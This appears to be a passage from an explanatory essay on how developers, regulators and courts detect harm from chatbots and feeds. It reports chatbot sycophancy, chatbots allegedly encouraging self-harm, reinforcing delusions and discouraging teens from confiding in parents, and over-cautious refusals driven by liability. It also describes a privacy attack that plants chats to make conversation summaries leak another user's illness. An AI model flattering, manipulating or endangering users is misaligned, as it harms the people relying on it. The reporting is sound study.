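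Sharma and colleagues then analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three risks had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average where there were signs that users had acted against their own values, partly because the method counted regret as one of those signs. But it was above average where users had adopted a false belief. These users resemble the ten people in the invented example who liked the advice that harmed them.

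People who leave ratings may differ from other users. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so it doesn't show which reply the user liked. The ratings also don't show how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. However, the pattern was similar across topics, so it doesn't arise just because people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

Training on these ratings could make the problem worse, but companies don't have to use them in raw form. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores replies during training. Anthropic had built this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. For each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite bad answers, they generated 32 replies and used the model's scores to choose among them. Choosing from more replies made little difference to how often the chosen reply weakened users' judgement,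 so the preference model neither added to the problem nor corrected it.

In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether Claude changed, its users changed, or different people started leaving ratings. For example, as models make fewer simple mistakes, complaints about those mistakes become rarer, and other conversations make up a larger share of the data.

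### Who gets to study the records

Companies have a conflict of interest when they study harm from their own products. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies using Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Each team analysed about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and details that would help people misuse Claude, but otherwise had no say over them (Anthropic, 2026). The Stanford team found that more than half of the conversations it studied involved consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

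The teams never saw the conversations, so they could not easily tell when a badly worded question had put conversations in the wrong categories. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but some that worked well there gave misleading results on conversations with Claude. The pilot also left out business customers and companies that build their own products on Claude. If an employer used such a product to screen job applicants, these studies would not show how it treated the applicants.

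Even summaries may not be private enough. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a copy of Clio on artificial medical chats and found that an outsider could plant chats that made the summaries reveal another user's illness. An earlier audit by Imperial College London, commissioned by Anthropic, had failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider this kind of attacker, and they recommend systems with mathematical privacy guarantees. Stronger protection usually means less detailed summaries, so a developer that adopts it may find fewer harms.

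### Reports of incidents and flaws

Incident databases collect accounts of past harm. The AI Incident Database covers all kinds of AI and includes the case in which British prosecutors cited invented judgments, while Charlotin's database covers courts. These databases can show that the same failure recurs in different places, but not how often it happens, because nobody knows how many uses went well or how many failures went unreported.

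User reports work best when the harm is easy to see. Users spotted the flattery in ChatGPT's April 2025 update almost immediately, because a single reply could reveal it. But a sick patient whom the care programme passed over could not have known that a cost forecast was the reason. Researchers found that fault only when they compared thousands of patients.

A flaw report describes a weakness in a system, whether or not it has hurt anyone yet. Obermeyer's team made one when it told the manufacturer about the problem with the cost label. Annamalai and colleagues reported their attack to Anthropic, which acknowledged the general risk, questioned how feasible the attack was, and described the fixes it was exploring.

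Clio was chosen for testing because it was the only system of its kind with enough published detail. Other companies have similar tools, but outsiders can't examine them as closely. A company may therefore have few reported flaws because its product is safe or because it discloses little.

Researchers may also hold back for fear of breaking a company's terms of use. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for flaw reports, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a way to send each report to every company whose product might share the flaw.

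### Letting the public help choose the target

Developers receive ratings, conversation records and incident reports after they have chosen a target. Users can also help choose the target. For example, clinicians helped design the sepsis alarm TREWS, but no study has isolated the effect of their involvement.

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot's behaviour and vote on one another's proposals. The researchers turned the most widely supported proposals into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge replies during training. They then trained one model on the public's constitution and, for comparison, another on Anthropic's own.

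The two constitutions overlapped by about half, but the public's put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. The two models scored about the same on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard benchmark.

Because the training was otherwise similar, the difference probably came from the principles. But the difference was in test scores, and nobody measured whether users were better off. The researchers also decided which proposals to merge and how to word them. People can only object to a target if they understand what it does. Patients consulted about the care programme might well have accepted "expected cost" as a sensible measure of need, unless somebody had shown them the health of patients with the same score.

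### Proposals to train for longer-term well-being

If later outcomes are better evidence of what people need, developers could train on them directly. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on immediate reactions misses slow effects on people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of control over their lives. It cites a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive with AI but gradually lost some of their expertise. The specialists could have been satisfied with the tool after each use, so ratings collected at those moments might not have shown the loss.

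Denton and colleagues also warn against treating repeat use as proof that a system serves its users. The companies behind recommender systems realised years ago that clicks were a poor guide to users' interests, and many switched to "long-term value". In practice they mostly measured this by whether people kept coming back, so compulsive use still counted as success.

Anderson and colleagues make the more specific proposal that each provider offer at least one mode it trains and tests for long-term well-being. Users could switch this mode on for personal matters. They would also choose whether the chatbot acts as a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks with them, or a "coach" that challenges them. Providers could continue ordinary training on preferences for coding or summarising.

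One of their examples is a user who keeps asking whether a romantic interest's silence means anything. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but over several weeks such answers can stop the user from facing the truth. A system that scores one reply at a time would never penalise them. Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal that could help:

- The cheapest scores each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as comforting users without endorsing their version of events. Researchers would first have to check that these features predict better outcomes.
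- A more expensive one uses a model that predicts, partway through a conversation, how things will turn out for the user.
- The most expensive compares whole conversations by what users report later, such as less regret.

The prediction model addresses the problem of crediting individual replies for a distant result. Each reply can earn the change it makes to the forecast:

reward = forecast after the reply − forecast before it

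Suppose, again with invented figures, that the model first predicts the user will score 50 out of 100 on a well-being survey a month later. A soothing reply lowers the forecast to 45, and a question about what the other person has actually said raises it to 60, so the replies receive rewards of −5 and +15. If the user's real score turns out to be 70, the remaining 10 points are added at the end, for a total of 20. That total equals the real score minus the first forecast, regardless of the forecasts in between. This gives the chatbot a training signal after every reply without changing which conversations score best overall. But if the survey measures the wrong thing, the method will still train the chatbot on the wrong target.

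### Attribution, privacy and the meaning of well-being

A month after a conversation, the user's life has changed in many ways unrelated to the chatbot. Denton and colleagues consider this a major obstacle, and add that diary studies and long-running surveys are hard to scale.

An A/B test solves part of the problem, because assigning users to versions at random should balance out other influences. But the groups have to be large. To detect a fall in the share of users who regret a decision from 30 to 28 per cent, a company would need about 8,000 answers per version by the usual statistical standards. If only 5 per cent of users answered the survey, the company would have to ask about 160,000 people per version. The largest companies could manage that, but the result would show only which version did better, not which replies made the difference. The users who answered might also differ from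 those who didn't.

Following people for weeks also means collecting more data about them. BITE kept browsing records on the user's own computer and asked permission each time before collecting any. Even so, three of its eight users wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses. Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups must be voluntary and collect as little data as possible. They point out that companies already train on substitutes such as engagement, which can affect users' lives without anyone checking how. That is a fair reply, but voluntary follow-ups may again miss silent users, since people in the worst situations may be the least likely to take part.

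Somebody also has to decide what counts as well-being. People and cultures disagree about it, and what is good for a user may be bad for others. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose the mode, see the reason for any pushback and overrule it, though they admit that default settings and labels would still steer people. Letting users choose also limits how much such a mode could achieve. Many users in Sharma and colleagues' study wanted Claude to confirm what they already believed, and such users may never pick the coach.

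Goodhart's law applies to delayed ratings too. A chatbot trained to reduce regret might give better advice, or it might learn to convince people that they had decided well. This is a good reason to use follow-ups only to evaluate chatbots at first, as Anderson and colleagues suggest, and to train on them only after researchers have validated them. OpenAI has added sycophancy tests to its launch process since April 2025, and a follow-up survey could serve as a further check if the model had not been trained on it. The survey would still miss users who had adopted a false belief and were glad of it. Finding them would require someone to check whether what the chatbot told them was true.

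## What laws and lawsuits require of developers

Anthropic chose to study its users' conversations, and OpenAI chose to test for sycophancy, but a law can require a developer to look for harm, and a lawsuit can make it pay for harm that has already happened. Either may reveal a wrong objective if the developer has to show what happens to users. The care programme would have passed a test of whether it met its own specification, because its cost forecasts were accurate.

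### The EU AI Act and the purpose a developer states

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on developers of "high-risk" systems. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess claims for public benefits or sort emergency patients. Ordinary social media feeds and general chatbots are not classified as high-risk.

Most of these duties depend on the system's "intended purpose", which means the use the developer has in mind, including its context and conditions. Regulators determine this purpose from the developer's instructions, technical documents and sales material. For example, a developer could describe the purpose of a care management score as forecasting spending or as finding patients who need extra help. Accurate cost forecasts are good evidence that the system works for the first purpose, but for the second the developer would have to justify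 using cost as a measure of need. Because sales material counts, a company can't easily give regulators only the first purpose while advertising the second to hospitals.

Three of the duties bear directly on the choice of objective:

- Risk management (Article 9): the developer must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and repeat the exercise throughout the system's life. It has to consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. It tests the system against metrics that it sets in advance and that must suit the intended purpose.
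- Data governance (Article 10): the developer must state its assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". This comes closest to asking whether a label is a good proxy.
- Post-market monitoring (Article 72): the developer must systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance after release, and use them to check that it still complies.

The Act addresses effects on people but largely leaves the choice of measure to the developer. A company could monitor the accuracy of its cost forecasts for years without checking patients' health. An inspector could object that this ignores a foreseeable risk, but would first have to think of that risk.

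None of the three duties applies yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation gave developers of stand-alone high-risk systems 16 more months, until 2 December 2027. Developers of AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which included medical devices in the 2024 text, have until August 2028. The amendment did not change the duties themselves for stand-alone systems, or delay the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, which took effect on 2 August 2026.

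Since February 2025, the Act has banned manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers chatbots and feeds, and it applies whether the distortion is a technique's aim or only its effect. But keeping someone chatting on a companion app for an extra minute after a goodbye would probably not count as significant harm.

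### Risk assessments for social media feeds

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess "systemic risks", including risks to children and to users' physical and mental well-being. They must do this every year and before they launch features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must also consider how their recommender systems contribute to the risks, take effective measures to reduce them and pay for an independent audit.

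A platform can break the law even when its system works as designed, for example if its feed maximises engagement but the platform fails to assess or reduce the harm. The weakness of this requirement is that the platform writes the first assessment itself, using data that outsiders mostly can't see.

These platforms must also offer at least one version of each feed that does not rely on profiling, such as a chronological one. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make this option easy to find on Facebook and Instagram and to stop automatically switching users back to the profiled feed. This rule helps people who already want a different feed but probably does little for everyone else. Few people look for such controls, and switching off X's algorithm did not measurably improve users' well-being.

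The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, has begun to treat engagement-driven design as a breach in itself:

- In February 2026 it issued preliminary findings against TikTok. It objected that features such as infinite scroll "reward" users with new videos and can put them into "autopilot mode", according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. TikTok called this "categorically false and entirely meritless".
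- In July it turned to Meta, as Euronews reported in *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026).
- In November it issued a second set of preliminary findings against TikTok, about "rabbit holes". The more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind the "For You" feed recommends, even if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* criticises both the company's risk assessment and its measures to reduce the risk.

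The Commission's preliminary findings are provisional, and the company can respond before a final decision. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of global turnover, which would be about $11 billion if TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reached the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025. But the process is slow. The Commission opened its case against TikTok in February 2024. Dittmer (2026) argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* that clear, binding rules on design would achieve more than quick fixes. Dittmer writes from the campaigners' side, since Amnesty International had documented the same rabbit holes in two studies.

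### California's law on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is AI. The operator must also have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

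An operator can check that it follows most of these rules without learning how its users are doing. An early draft of the bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that restriction. A company can therefore comply with the rules while training a companion chatbot to prolong conversations, for example by answering every goodbye with "one more thing".

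From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. That number is a poor proxy for safety. Suppose 10,000 users are in crisis, and a chatbot refers 4,000 of them along with 6,000 users who are not. The operator reports 10,000 referrals. If the operator then improves the chatbot so that it refers 8,000 of the users in crisis and only 1,000 others, the reported number falls to 9,000, although twice as many people in crisis got a referral.

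### The federal rule on patient care decision tools

In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule against discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". It applies to hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funding, not to developers as such. They must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through any tool that supports clinical decisions, whether or not it uses AI. Since 1 May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use any of these traits as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each.

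The duty to search would not have covered the care programme's software, because the software did not use race and its bias came from the label. The general ban could still apply, but someone would first have to compare the health of Black and White patients with equal scores, and the rule does not explicitly require that comparison.

Enforcement also looks uncertain. An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases of "disparate impact", in which a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage. Using cost as a model's prediction target is a typical example. In October 2025 a federal judge in Mississippi struck out the rule's protections for gender identity, but the decision did not affect those for race, age or disability.

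### Verdicts and settlements over social media design

Regulators set duties in advance, while courts usually examine alleged past harm. The American cases have reached very different stages.

| Case | Stage | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| A young woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Jury verdict, March 2026 | Both negligent; $6 million in damages; Meta has appealed |
| New Mexico against Meta, child safety | Jury verdict, March 2026; judge's order, August | Meta broke the state's Unfair Practices Act; $942 million |
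| 48 states against Meta | Settlement, August 2026 | Up to $18 billion and changes to the apps; no verdict |
| Two teenagers against four platforms, Los Angeles | Settlements, by November 2026 | No verdict |
| Kentucky against Character.AI | Filed January 2026 | Allegations only |
| Eight states against OpenAI | Filed October 2026 | Allegations only |

The first Los Angeles case concerned a 20-year-old woman, known in court as KGM or Kaley, who said a childhood addiction to social media had worsened her mental health. The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in causing her harm (BNN Bloomberg, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. A judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta, which has appealed, said teenagers'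 mental health is too complex to blame on "a single app". Google has said that YouTube will appeal too.

Thousands of similar suits are pending, and courts try a few first to help both sides estimate what the rest may be worth. The second trial would have tested the claims of two teenagers who blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for their compulsive use. TikTok, YouTube and Meta settled with them, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Snap then settled too, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*. The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people. Settlements give other developers little guidance on which designs a court would find careless.

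The states' settlement with Meta goes further by changing the product. It sets a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, according to ABC7 New York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). It also disables features such as "like" counts. Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, in *META REACHES $18B SETTLEMENT WITH STATES*, note that the deal needed a court's approval and that Florida stayed out because its attorney general thought it too weak. Meta pays the full amount only if TikTok and YouTube make similar concessions, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims*. That condition reflects the risk that a company will lose teenagers to its rivals if it makes its feed less compelling.

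### The suits against OpenAI and Character.AI

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that it built ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. The states are alleging sycophancy, which OpenAI admitted was present in the April 2025 update, but they still have to prove the harm. According to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents.

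Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI over alleged safety risks in ChatGPT, seeking penalties, damages and changes to the product. Some also want the courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show the models are aligned with human values (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). Florida had already sued in June, and dozens of private suits are under way.

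OpenAI answers that it works with outside experts and has built protections for young people, including parental controls and break reminders. It also says teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity. These cases concern the heaviest users, whose time on ChatGPT is hard to infer from an average. If 95 per cent of teenagers spent five minutes a day and the rest spent three hours, the average would still be under 14 minutes.

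In October, Kentucky disclosed previously redacted passages that made its complaint against Character.AI more specific. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, describes the complaint's examples from 2025. In one, a chatbot allegedly told a user worried about their weight to starve for a week or two. In another, when a user was thinking about self-harm, a chatbot allegedly suggested new places to cut. The state alleges that some of the users were children but does not specify which ones, and the circumstances of the conversations are unclear. Character.AI has since restricted open-ended chats for minors and added tools for users in crisis. Oberoi tried to reproduce the behaviour but could not.

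### What plaintiffs have to prove

In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that its design fell short of what a reasonably careful company would have chosen, and that this caused their injury.

Plaintiffs focus on design partly because Section 230, a federal law, largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, by contrast, are the platform's own work. A chatbot's developer has a weaker claim to that protection because its model writes the replies, but it can argue that the replies are protected speech. Character.AI made this argument in Florida after the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III sued over his suicide. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept it at that early stage, and allowed product liability claims that concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its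 replies. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the case. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) expects OpenAI to raise the same free-speech defence and to argue that the people harmed were in crisis long before they used ChatGPT.

That second argument is about causation. In California, a plaintiff must prove that the company's negligence was a substantial factor in the harm, but not that it was the only one. Meta's point about complexity is therefore not enough to defeat a claim, though that complexity does make the jury's task hard. In the feed experiments, re-ranking or switching off the algorithm had no clear effect on adults' well-being. An average effect near zero is compatible with serious harm to a few people, but it doesn't show who they are.

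Foreseeability depends on what a careful company would have expected, and complaints are useful evidence of that. Kentucky cites a March 2025 email in which a user told Character.AI's help centre that a chatbot had urged them to throw themselves off a bridge. After that email, the company would struggle to argue that a similar reply was unforeseeable.

State consumer protection laws avoid much of the problem of causation. The eight states mainly have to prove that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety, not that ChatGPT made a particular person ill. New Mexico won its child safety case against Meta this way. In October, a judge there ordered Meta to pay a further $25 billion in a separate case about privacy and hate speech. Meta says it will appeal that order. However, a case about honesty only partly addresses a system's objective, because a company could respond with franker warnings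 and keep the same reward signal. Arizona's suit is broader and challenges ChatGPT's design as well as its marketing, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*.

A new EU directive on product liability will soon make it easier for plaintiffs to prove their claims. It treats software as a product and counts medically recognised psychological harm as damage. Courts may order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once the plaintiff shows that it is likely. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

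### Internal metrics as evidence

The data a company uses to improve its product can also help to prove a case against it. Suppose a platform tests autoplay on half of its teenage users and then keeps the feature. In the test, users with autoplay spent 3 per cent more time on the app than those without it, but 12 per cent of them reported losing sleep, compared with 9 per cent of the others (all figures are invented).

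In court, this one test would show that the company knew about the harm, had a safer design ready and rejected it for 3 per cent more use. It would be much weaker evidence about any one teenager. Of every 12 autoplay users who lost sleep, about 9 would have lost it anyway, so the chance that autoplay caused a particular plaintiff's sleep loss is around 25 per cent, though it could be higher because autoplay may also have made bad sleepers sleep worse. Civil courts usually require more than 50 per cent, so the plaintiff would need more personal evidence, such as records of use at three in the morning.

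Internal warnings can also serve as evidence. The warnings at Facebook about emoji weights and at OpenAI about the April 2025 update are relevant to what the companies could foresee, but they do not prove that anyone was harmed.

Companies may stop measuring harm to avoid creating evidence against themselves. In court filings that became public in November 2025, American school districts allege that Meta ended an internal study after it found that people who left Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Whichever account is true, a company that never studies harm is harder to sue than one that finds harm and does nothing. The DSA and the AI Act reduce the incentive to avoid such studies by requiring some measurement.

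### What each approach can detect, how soon and at whose cost

| Approach | What it can detect | How soon | Who bears the cost at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Risks that the developer foresees or chooses to monitor | Before sale and during use, from December 2027 | Developer |
| Digital Services Act | Patterns across millions of users | Yearly assessments, but about two years from opening a case to preliminary findings | Platform |
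| SB 243 | Missing notices and crisis protocols | Since January 2026 | Chatbot operator |
| Patient care rule | Tools that use race, sex, age and similar traits as inputs | Since May 2025 | Hospital or insurer |
| Private lawsuits | Serious harm that a person can trace to a product | Often years after the harm | Injured person and their lawyers |

Lawsuits can penalise a harm that no regulator thought of, and they can force a company to hand over internal documents. But, as with user reports, people have to know they were harmed before they can act, and the patients whom the care programme passed over didn't know. Harm that is small for each person also rarely reaches a court, because one person's loss is too little to pay for a lawyer. For both kinds of harm, compulsory assessment is more promising, provided it covers outcomes as well as the developer's chosen metric.

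The patient care rule puts the burden on hospitals, which can do the least about the label a tool was trained to predict. A hospital can stop using a tool, but it usually can't retrain it and may not even know what the tool predicts. Hospitals can ask developers for that information before buying, and they have some bargaining power because many of them must follow the rule.

### Paperwork and overcautious products

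*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes of 2026 were mostly cosmetic and only bought time. Mills reports that the European Commission estimates the extra cost of compliance at €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain kinds of high-risk AI. A company that sells one product to hundreds of hospitals would hardly notice this cost, but a hospital building a tool for its own wards might abandon the project.

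The more serious complaint is that developers may spend the money on documents and learn little from them. A developer could write a long risk file in which every metric suits the stated purpose without anyone having checked a single patient's outcome. This is a reason to improve what the law asks for, but not necessarily to reduce it. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the care programme by comparing its scores with health records the hospital already held. A regulator would learn more from a short report of that comparison than from a long description of how the developer manages risk.

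Liability can also lead developers to make their products too cautious. A developer faces a lawsuit if its chatbot encourages a suicide, but seldom if the chatbot refuses to talk to a lonely person who would have benefited. SB 243 adds to this incentive because an operator could owe at least $1,000 for a missing referral but nothing for a needless one. Fear of liability may also explain why the hospital chatbot in China was so cautious about antibiotics.

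Time limits and bans are crude for a similar reason. The two-hour default in Meta's settlement treats an evening spent planning a trip with friends the same as one lost to scrolling. Character.AI's restriction on open-ended chats for minors protects some teenagers from dangerous replies but takes away something others found helpful. Both measures are easy to enforce because they rely on information companies can already record, such as minutes and ages. The companies' own safeguards allegedly failed children, so a blunt limit may still be better for them than waiting for a precise one. To judge whether the limit worked, a regulator would have to find out how the teenagers are doing as well as whether they spend less time on the app.
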